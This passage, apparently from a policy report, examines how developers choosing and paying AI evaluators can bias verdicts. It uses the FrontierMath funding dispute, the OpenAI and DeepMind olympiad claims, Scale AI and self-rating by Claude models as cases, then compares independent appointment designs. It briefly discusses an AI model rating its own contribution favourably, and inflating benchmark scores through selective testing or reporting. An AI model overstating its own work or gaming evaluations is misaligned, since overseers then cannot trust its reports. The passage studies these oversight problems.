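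Issuers can benefit from shopping for ratings even when agencies don't inflate them. Bolton and colleagues cite Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), who assumed that agencies report their information truthfully. Issuers could still exploit naive investors, and they had more opportunity to do so when the information was noisier. This agrees with the best-of-three calculation, where the distortion is proportional to the evaluators' errors.

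The theory applies to AI when users take verdicts at face value and developers can withhold the ones they dislike. Reputation is probably a weaker check on evaluators in AI than in finance. Investors notice when a highly rated bond defaults, but if an evaluator wrongly finds that a model can't help with a cyberattack, the error may never be discovered.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one would have cost a typical textile plant around 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably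 did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

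To measure how truthful the ordinary audits were, the colleges made similar unannounced visits to plants in the control group. Auditors there had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower, on average, than the colleges found. In 29% of cases, they had falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they looked compliant but not suspiciously low. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of about 80%. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest sites.

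In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' work in the two groups, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain it. Psychologists had suggested that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in Gujarat, at least, the same firms reported more truthfully when somebody other than the client chose and paid them and might check their work.

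The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. They give non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses helped separately, and they argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants could still choose whom to rehire. Random assignment alone would not produce good readings if the fee did not cover the cost of taking them. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. The extra pay also did not make honesty profitable by itself, because the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees while doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the auditor's costs.

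The Gujarat study is therefore strong evidence that letting the audited party choose and pay its auditor can corrupt verdicts, but weaker evidence for any single remedy. It also applies only partly to AI, because some AI evaluations cannot be rechecked the way pollution readings can. A second team could return to the same chimney or outlet and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. An outside group can do something similar for a computer-graded test if it gets the same model and tasks, but no equivalent instrument exists for judging whether a research idea is useful.

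Academic journals are in some ways a closer comparison, because reviewers make expert judgements and authors don't pay them. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers. In 2006, Sara Schroter and colleagues compared author-suggested reviewers with editor-chosen ones at ten biomedical journals. The two groups wrote reviews of similar quality, but the author-suggested reviewers were more likely to favour publication. Elizabeth Wager and colleagues found the same pattern that year at BioMed Central journals. Authors may have suggested friends, or specialists who think highly of that line of research, and the studies can't fully separate the two. Either way, the choice of reviewer affected the recommendation, and an editor who checked only the quality of the reviews would have missed it.

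### Who paid for FrontierMath

The Gujarat study could show bias because somebody measured the same pollution again. Few AI cases offer such a comparison. More often, readers can't rule out that a conflict influenced the verdict, so they stop relying on it even though it may be correct. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is unusual because it has provided some evidence on both bias and lost credibility.

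The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that, in its own tests, the model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, and it still did not explain who owned the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned Epoch to write harder problems, so Epoch was earning repeat business from a company whose models it was ranking.

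Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, criticized Epoch for asking contributors to keep their problems strictly confidential without telling them who would see them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

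Some readers pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems would not remove OpenAI's advantage. OpenAI could still test many small or half-trained models on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, while a rival could learn only what Epoch told it about the rival's own finished models. OpenAI's score could then rise faster than its general ability in mathematics.

The set of 50 problems was a partial safeguard. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions, and that a proper test would use problems nobody at the company had seen. He had a point, since a company that has the questions can work out the answers. For Tier 4, its hardest set, Epoch later withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems. This protection is also incomplete, because Epoch has to send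 the questions to OpenAI's servers whenever it tests one of the company's models.

If OpenAI's access inflated its scores, its models should do better on the problems OpenAI can see than on equally difficult ones that Epoch withheld. Epoch published this comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problem set | Solved, problems and solutions open to OpenAI | Solved, held-out set |
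|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not been given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, with five of the eight problems it solved coming from this held-out set. Epoch found no evidence in the GPT-5.2 result of over-fitting, which would have made the model unusually good at the particular problems OpenAI could see.

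That is fair, but the comparison does not prove that access was harmless. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others. Epoch could test for this by running models from other developers, which had access to neither set. If those models scored higher on the held-out problems by a similar margin, difficulty would explain the gap. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch found that this difference was not statistically significant, but OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the difference at about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with a substantial one. OpenAI also had the questions for all 290 problems, so this comparison can detect only the benefit of having the solutions.

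OpenAI's original figure for o3 is harder to assess. At the time, Epoch's lead mathematician thought it was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. Epoch's later results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, given the model more computing time, or used a different selection of problems. A developer can make any of these choices honestly, and each can raise a score. A developer's interest is more likely to affect a result through such choices than through secret training on the answers, and withholding the answers does nothing to prevent this.

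FrontierMath lost credibility even though no one showed that OpenAI's access had biased Epoch's own measurements. The loss still hurts Epoch. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems, and the corrections it listed all raised the scores of OpenAI models. Epoch may have been entirely right, but a sceptic would more easily accept the same corrections from an institute that OpenAI had not funded. The conflict remains, but Epoch now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so mathematicians can learn about it before they contribute.

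### Two gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The two companies' graders had been appointed in different ways.

Google officially entered its model in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). IMO coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students', according to Google DeepMind (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered. OpenAI instead arranged its own grading. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and finalised the scores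 after agreeing unanimously. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, a blog post from the time, noted that OpenAI had not said how it paid the three or on what terms they worked.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal, because the graders had not used the official marking guidelines. Luong had a conflict of interest too, since he worked for OpenAI's direct competitor, but his argument does not depend on his motives. OpenAI's claimed score of 35 was exactly the mark needed for gold that year, so it would have dropped to silver if an official grader had taken off a single point.

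OpenAI's claim was weaker than Google's because the company had chosen the graders itself and outsiders knew little about the terms they worked under. This doesn't show that the graders were lenient. They were former medallists, who know what a complete Olympiad proof looks like, and requiring independent marking followed by unanimity is stricter than taking the most generous of three marks. But they and the official coordinators marked different proofs, so the equal scores don't show whether the two groups applied equal standards. The official coordinators could have resolved this by marking OpenAI's proofs as well.

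The choice of which results to publish may have mattered more than who did the marking. A company that has not entered a contest can try the problems in private and say nothing if its model does badly, so the public hears mainly about the successes, however strictly the graders mark. If a company enters officially, people are more likely to notice when it reports no result, though entering does not by itself oblige it to publish a poor one.

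OpenAI also announced its score first. In a statement Willison also quotes, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their recognition. A later correction would have had to compete for attention with the headlines from OpenAI's announcement.

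### Scale AI after Meta's investment

A conflict can also arise after a careful choice of evaluator. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, selected Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the institute and Scale's research laboratory would develop the tests jointly, and Scale would run them for developers of any size that wanted to take part.

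A public body had appointed Scale AI, but the company already had commercial interests in the industry. Its main business was supplying training data for AI models, so the developers who came to it for an evaluation might also be its customers. It also had an interest in particular tests, because its laboratory had co-created Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult reasoning benchmark that the company promoted in its announcement. Scale told developers that they could decide whether to share their results with the government. If they withheld disappointing ones, the institute would see a skewed set of verdicts, even if Scale had done nothing wrong and each verdict was accurate.

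Four months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. The government's chosen evaluator now had a frontier model developer as a large shareholder. Any other developer that used the service would have had to show an unreleased model to a company partly owned by a competitor, and Scale would have had an obvious reason to rate Meta's models favorably.

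Meta's investment damaged Scale's credibility as an evaluator because neither Meta's rivals nor the public had a good way to check Scale's judgments, even though there is no evidence that it misjudged a model before or after the sale. The institute could not have prevented this by examining Scale more closely in February. An evaluator can lose its independence overnight, so whoever appoints it has to be able to withdraw the appointment when its ownership changes.

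### When a developer's own models do the rating

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses no outside grader. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

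The index poses a slightly different problem from the self-preference that Carro and colleagues warn about, because the rater has to decide how much credit Claude deserves for work it did with people. A model that favours its own writing would probably also favour its own contribution, but nobody outside Anthropic has measured the effect. The model has no financial interest in the result, but Anthropic has a stake in it, and also chose the rater, wrote the definitions and published the result.

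A steady bias would distort the estimate of Claude's share in any one month more than it would distort the trend. If the rater always doubled Claude's true share, the real figure for August would be 13%, but the rise since February would still be steep. The trend would become unreliable if Anthropic changed the rater during that time, or if newer versions of Claude became better at describing their work in ways that a related model rates highly.

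Anthropic's employees would not necessarily do better. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied partly on survey evidence to assess how far its models could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned that evidence, citing earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. Employees may misjudge how much a model helped them, and they have a financial interest in the company's success. Outsiders could re-rate a random sample of the same work without knowing which parts Claude had done. Their ratings would show whether Claude had overrated its own work, and by how much.

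## Ways to take the choice of evaluator out of the developer's hands

Even when conflict-of-interest rules exclude evaluators who own shares in the developer, the developer can still pick whichever remaining evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Several proposals would therefore give the choice to an independent fund, a lottery, a public body or the evaluators themselves. All of them still need conflict-of-interest rules, because an impartial process can select a team that has a stake in the verdict.

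### Conflict rules for evaluators the developer chooses

METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

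AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, according to Brundage and colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues report that, under AEF-1, anyone who directly owns equity in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should step aside.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules miss many of the ties that matter. On his reading, the check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor, but nothing expressly bars a competitor from controlling it, so a company in Scale AI's position after Meta's investment might comply by disclosing that stake. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also objects that AEF-1 does not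 address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the Forum's twelve members, many of which share funders and personnel. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. These links show how small the field is. They don't show that anybody slanted a verdict, but they do mean that two members who agree may not be giving fully independent opinions.

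Brundage and colleagues' rules are stricter than AEF-1 in some respects and looser in others. The lead auditor may not hold direct equity in the company, but other team members may if they disclose it. Audit firms should not sell consulting to the companies they audit, or depend on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task.

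Brundage and colleagues concede that, under such rules, evaluators still hope for repeat work and access, and they wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, bars payments that depend on findings and also bars other significant business between the evaluator and the company. It still lets companies choose the evaluators they embed.

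### Five designs

#### An accredited list

An accrediting body sets requirements, checks the staff, methods and conflicts of interest of the evaluators who apply, and publishes a list of those who pass. The developer picks an evaluator from the list and pays it. The body inspects some of the finished work and can remove an evaluator from the list. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. They would have an "auditor of auditors" do the inspections, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

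A list of this kind keeps out unqualified evaluators and, if the rules are strict, those who own shares in the developer. It doesn't remove evaluators' hope of repeat work, and the developer can still shop within the list for a favorable verdict. Kalkar and colleagues point out that banks shopped for ratings among government-designated agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

#### An independent fund

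*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and good internal security. Assessors would move to another developer after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

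With the fund, an evaluator's next fee no longer depends on whether the developer is satisfied. The fund doesn't affect shares, future jobs or the developer's control of access. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to recruit the first members and provide the first money. Contributors could threaten to leave a voluntary fund whose assessors annoyed them.

Kalkar and colleagues close that gap by making payment compulsory and in advance. Under their plan, one body decides which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator collects the fees and assigns the work. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks each bidder's competence before comparing prices. The developer can object to the chosen evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest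 or a gap in its qualifications. The administrator pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, and never pays more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money goes into a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new clearinghouse that would handle both accreditation and funding. Combining them is simpler, but whoever captured such a body could decide both who qualifies and who gets the work. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the two decisions separate, but that would require building more institutions.

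#### Random assignment

In a lottery, an administrator keeps a pool of qualified teams, excludes any with a conflict of interest in the case, and draws one at random. A central fund pays the team a flat fee, and a second team may repeat part of the work. Gujarat's pollution regulator tested much the same arrangement, with good results.

If two teams in a pool of ten are lenient, a developer that can choose its evaluator can get a lenient one whenever it wants, while a random draw will give it one 20% of the time. The draw also limits favouritism by the administrator, who can influence which teams enter the pool but not which one is picked. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation as one way to share work among equally qualified evaluators. Rotation spreads the work as evenly as a draw, but a developer that knows whose turn is next can time a release to get the evaluator it prefers.

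A lottery is as likely to pick the worst team in the pool as the best. Separate pools for biology, hacking and other subjects would help, but each would be smaller.

#### A public body

A public body can test the model with its own staff or appoint somebody else to do it. Britain's financial regulator uses outside experts in its "skilled person" reviews, which Kalkar and colleagues take as a model. The regulator orders an independent review of a firm, and the firm pays for it. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, so this approach would take the choice away from an AI developer only if the regulator made the appointment.

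This design removes the evaluator's commercial interest in the fee, but a public body has political interests, and its staff may hope to work for a developer later. The body also needs a legal right of access to developers' models. The European Commission already has the power to investigate models, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would specify what that power covers. The April draft included the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the systems that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its employees.

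#### Outsiders who choose themselves

Under this design, a law or company policy protects researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they test in good faith. The researchers choose the model and the question, follow published rules, report dangerous flaws responsibly, and publish their results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for such legal protection. Brundage and colleagues support it only for researchers who don't steal or misuse sensitive information. They add that the law must not let both the developer and the auditor escape liability for harm.

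These evaluators choose themselves, so the developer cannot pick friendly ones. They are also better placed than invited testers to find out whether a company detects and stops misuse across many accounts, because the company would treat a known tester differently from an ordinary user. However, legal protection does not give them funding or access to models before release. Self-selection also creates a bias, because people who expect a model to be dangerous are more likely to spend months looking for the danger. In addition, frightening results are easier to publish than reassuring ones.

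### Why somebody else should choose

Most users of a verdict have to take it on trust, and a developer's choice of evaluator can distort the verdict even if every evaluator is honest. The case for independent appointment starts with these two problems.

Developers can reply that they know their systems best, and therefore know which outsiders could test them properly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise. Developers do have this knowledge, but they could also use it to choose the team that would find the fewest problems. They can share what they know without making the decision. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on the call for bids, but not vote on who wins.

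Conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure help a good deal, but they are not enough. A reader who knows that the developer paid the evaluator can read the report more sceptically. However, no register of interests records an evaluator's fear of losing access, and a developer need not disclose which other teams it considered or why it didn't choose them.

The argument also depends on finding an appointing party that would choose better than the developer, which is its weakest point. An official who knows little about AI might pick the evaluator with the best marketing. A fund without legal powers might appoint an excellent team that the developer then refuses to admit. Many of the institutions in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't yet exist, and neither do criteria for certifying AI evaluators. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows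 the risk of partial independence. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board, but the Board still relies on Meta to top the trust up.

A weak appointing body needs powers that a developer cannot ignore. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration authority make binding decisions in disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence", so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw conclusions against a company that refuses access without good reason. If the appointing body can't judge evaluators' competence, choosing among accredited teams by lottery may be safer than relying on its opinion.

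Political capture is harder to prevent. A government could appoint lenient evaluators for a national champion and harsh ones for a company that had criticised it. Brundage and colleagues would give several governments the power to appoint and remove members of the oversight board, draw funding from varied sources, and reserve many of the seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. These safeguards would make capture slower and more visible, but they would do little about shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues, who admit that political and ideological conflicts need more research, warn of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators who belong to the same networks as developers' staff. Even an impartial official who appoints from that group will appoint people who think alike.

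The gain in independence has to outweigh any loss of expertise, security and time. Qualified evaluators are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. Moving the choice from the developer to a fund does not reduce that number. Rules that exclude people with ties to the developer do reduce it, but those rules would be just as necessary if the developer chose its own evaluators. The shortage is therefore a reason to train academics, form consortia and write exclusions carefully, but a poor reason to leave the choice with the developer.

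The objection from secrecy is that every outsider who sees an unreleased model could leak it. RUSI (2026), a report by a British security think tank with support from Google, classifies the security risks of outside access and sets out controls. Other industries let outsiders work on monitored devices, at the company's premises or in isolated teams, and these methods work the same way whoever appointed the outsider. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that qualifies evaluators also vet their security, and that evaluators who mishandle secrets be punished. The developer would still have to admit people it might not have trusted, and an evaluator that moves between competitors could carry information from one to another. It is reasonable to let the developer object on specific security grounds, as long as somebody else rules on the objection.

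Delay may be the most practical complaint. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count that leading developers release a new model about every two months, and a full round of bids, committee votes and challenges could take that long. The appointing party can avoid most of the delay by choosing an evaluator for a year or two instead of for each model. The evaluator then already knows the developer's systems when the next model arrives, but it also has longer to grow close to the developer's staff, which Koivula and Tlaie's rotation would limit.

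These answers make a good case for independent appointment when a verdict has serious consequences and few people can check it. The case is much weaker for a programming test that any university can rerun on a public model.

### Which evaluations need an independent appointment most

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, offers a way to sort evaluations. It deals mainly with who should design a test, but the researchers note that designing, running and interpreting one are hard to separate. They consider four arrangements: a government institute designs the test alone, the institute designs it with contractors, the institute funds outsiders to design it, or the AI company designs it.

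Some of their criteria concern the risk and others the method.

| Criterion | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Does the test need rare expertise, for instance in virology? |
| Sensitive information | Do the designers need security clearance? |
| Urgency | Could the harm come soon, with no adequate test available? |
| Incentives | Does the designer benefit from preventing the harm? |
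| Model access | Do the designers need more than the public can use? |
| Cost | Who can afford the data, experts and computing power? |
| Technical skill | Does the method require detailed knowledge of AI systems? |
| Verifiability | Could a public body tell whether the test works? |

Governments would first use the criteria to identify who is capable of designing the test. They would then ask which of those candidates could do it fastest, which are independent enough given the seriousness of the risk, and whether anybody would notice a bad test. The last question is the most useful for appointments in general. A company with a conflict of interest can design a test fairly safely if a public body can quickly find out that the test doesn't work. When checking is slow or impossible, governments have to choose an independent designer.

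The memo applies this to two biological risks. Designing a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and extensive access, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign that work to government institutes. To test whether a model helps people by explaining information that is already public, the institutes could fund several outside groups to run studies with human volunteers. They might also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. Thurnherr and colleagues add that few people are currently proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations, and this shortage makes independence harder to achieve.

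### Five qualified teams, three with ties to the developer

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, though nobody knows this yet. Only five teams are qualified to test it, and the three most skilled have ties to the developer because they learned much of what they know by working with it. Assume also that when a team with ties finds the danger, there is a one in five chance that it describes the danger so mildly that officials mistake the report for a clean result.

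| Team | Tie to the developer | Chance of finding the danger | Chance of reporting it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its leading virologist, a former employee, owns shares | 90% | 72% |
| B | Evaluation fees from the developer make up 40% of its income | 85% | 68% |
| C | Its director has a job offer from the developer | 80% | 64% |
| D, a government team | None | 70% | 70% |
| E, a small university group | None | 55% | 55% |

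The numbers are invented. They also ignore false alarms, so a team that called every model dangerous would look perfect.

With an accredited list, a developer that wants a clean verdict would do best to hire E, the university group, which satisfies every conflict rule and is the least likely to find anything. Officials would then have a 55% chance of learning about the danger. Stricter rules that removed A, B and C would not help, because E would still be on the list. A developer that wanted to know the truth would hire A, but outsiders can't tell which kind of developer they are dealing with.

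If an independent fund pays for evaluations, B no longer depends on the developer for its fees. If that removes its reason to be mild, its chance of clearly reporting the danger rises from 68% to 85%, without anyone training new experts. The fund can't do the same for A, whose virologist still owns her shares, or for C, whose director still has the job offer. B also still needs the developer to give it access, so the fund would need the power to require this.

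If an official initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 50%, and no team raised false alarms, a clean report from E would lower her estimate to 31%, while one from B, with the fund paying, would lower it to 13%.

Choosing B over A means giving up five percentage points of skill. The fund should accept that loss unless it believes that A would report a danger clearly more than 94% of the time, which is 85 divided by 90. If B were busy and D were the next best choice, the threshold would fall to 78%. Requiring independence therefore sacrifices the most skill when the untied teams are much weaker than the tied ones, and an appointing party may then be right to tolerate a small conflict. But it can't observe a team's candour directly, so it should be wary of its own guess.

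A random draw among B, D and E, again with central payment, gives a 70% chance on average. That is 15 percentage points better than the developer's most self-serving choice and 15 points worse than the choice of a fund that can recognise B's skill. Including A and C in the draw would lower the average by less than one point, because their skill nearly makes up for their mildness. Letting the fund choose is better if its judgement can be trusted, but the draw protects against the risk that the developer has influenced the fund.

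A public body that tests the model itself would use D and have a 70% chance, perhaps more if classified information about pathogens improved the test. It could instead appoint B and pay the fee, which would give the same result as the fund. The obvious way to strengthen D would be to hire A's virologist, but Brundage and colleagues note that former employees may find it hard to sell shares in a private company at short notice.

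Self-appointed outsiders could not examine the model until the public could use it too. Several teams might then look for the danger at once and might well find it between them, but the novice might also find it. The outsiders' legal protection would also need tight limits on publication, because a report showing exactly how to get the instructions out of the model would itself be dangerous.

The fund could also appoint two teams. If B and D missed the danger independently of each other, at least one would report it 95.5% of the time. The AI Evaluator Forum favours several evaluators for this sort of reason in its letter, and wants them to be free to say where they disagree. B and D would probably share some methods and blind spots, so the real figure would be lower. Appointing both would also use two of the world's five qualified teams on a single model.

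D could also lead the evaluation, with A's virologist as a subcontractor who helps design the hardest questions but does not write the conclusion. AEF-1's rule on shares would exclude her, while Brundage and colleagues would let her take part if she disclosed her shares. This would work better than appointing B alone only if her help raised D's chance from 70% to more than 85%. D might end up signing a verdict that was really hers. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor can serve as a front for a subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

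## What subject expertise adds to an assessment

In the biology example, each of the five teams had a single probability of finding the danger. In a real team, that probability would depend on several skills, of which subject knowledge is only one.

An evaluator's expertise can match a task more or less closely. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent measure the electrical resistance of tiny graphene devices at very low temperatures and work out how the carbon sheets in each device were stacked. An astrophysicist would match this task only in its field, physics. Someone who measures resistance in thin materials would match it in subfield, and someone who has worked out the stacking of four-layer graphene from such measurements would match the exact task.

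Expertise in the exact subfield can decide a verdict. One common stacking of four-layer graphene produces two resistance peaks close to the point where the device has no net charge. All five AI sessions on the four-layer device at first mistook the peaks for a sign that two regions of it had different numbers of charge carriers. A physicist from a neighbouring subfield might well have accepted that explanation. One session, which worked without the laboratory's notes, relied partly on the peaks to identify the stacking, and its answer differed from the expert's.

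Seniority is a poor substitute for expertise in the specific task being assessed. A famous physicist who last took a particular measurement twenty years ago may interpret the resulting curves less well than a doctoral student who took it last month. Elicitation, or getting a system to show what it can do, is a separate skill. So is measurement, which means knowing how many trials to run, what to compare the results with, and how to keep graders from learning which system they are grading.

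### A virologist and an AI engineer

Suppose officials want to know whether a model can help a beginner with a difficult laboratory procedure in virology. A virologist who has done the procedure hundreds of times asks the model the question she would ask a colleague. She gets a vague answer, tries twice more and reports that the model is useless. An AI engineer breaks the problem into steps, gives the model search tools, generates twenty answers and ends up with a detailed protocol, but he can't tell whether it would work.

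Suppose the model can produce a working protocol. The virologist has a 30% chance of eliciting one and a 95% chance of recognising it, so she reaches the right verdict 28.5% of the time. For the engineer the chances are 90% and 60%, which gives 54%. But if he misjudges bad protocols as often as good ones, he will also raise a false alarm about 40% of the time when the model can produce only plausible nonsense. If he elicited the protocol and she judged it, they would reach the right verdict 85.5% of the time (90% × 95%).

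The numbers are invented, but multiplying them shows why more of the same expertise can help so little. Perfect recognition would raise the virologist's result by only 1.5 percentage points, while the engineer's skill at elicitation would raise it by 57. The virologist will also tend to understate what the model can do, while the engineer will tend to overstate it.

In practice the two skills overlap, because asking a model for the right thing takes some knowledge of the subject. Gomez and colleagues also asked their agent to look for superconductivity (zero electrical resistance) in a device that an expert already knew to be superconducting. In one session the agent searched only part of the range it could reach and concluded that the device did not superconduct. The operator pointed this gap out in a single message, and the agent then found the superconductor. An evaluator who didn't know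 where else to look might have recorded a failure.

Written advice from specialists also helped. Six models each designed a key measurement repeatedly, sometimes with the laboratory's full notes and sometimes with only its software tools. The designs scored 0.43 higher on average with the notes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Crediting the model alone for a result like that would be misleading, because the specialists' notes contributed to it.

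### Specialist second readings in medicine

Testing whether specialists are more accurate requires a correct answer that doesn't come from the specialists. Medicine sometimes has one, because surgery, a tissue sample or the later course of an illness can reveal what a patient had.

*Second-Opinion Consultations in Neuroradiology* (Zan, Yousem and colleagues, 2010) compared outside radiologists' reports with second readings by neuroradiologists at Johns Hopkins. The two differed in a clinically important way in 7.7% of about 4,500 cases. Where a definite diagnosis later became available, the second reading was right 84% of the time. This is good evidence for specialist readings, although most of the scans never had such a check. A second reader may also know more about the patient than the first did, in which case expertise explains only part of the improvement.

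The reference standard is often a panel of experts. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies, and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. Those who read fewer breast cases each week agreed with the panel less often. Practice at the exact task therefore seems to help, although the study can't rule out that experienced readers merely share the panel's habits. Nobody knows how often the panel was wrong about the borderline cases.

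### AI graders and expert graders of proofs

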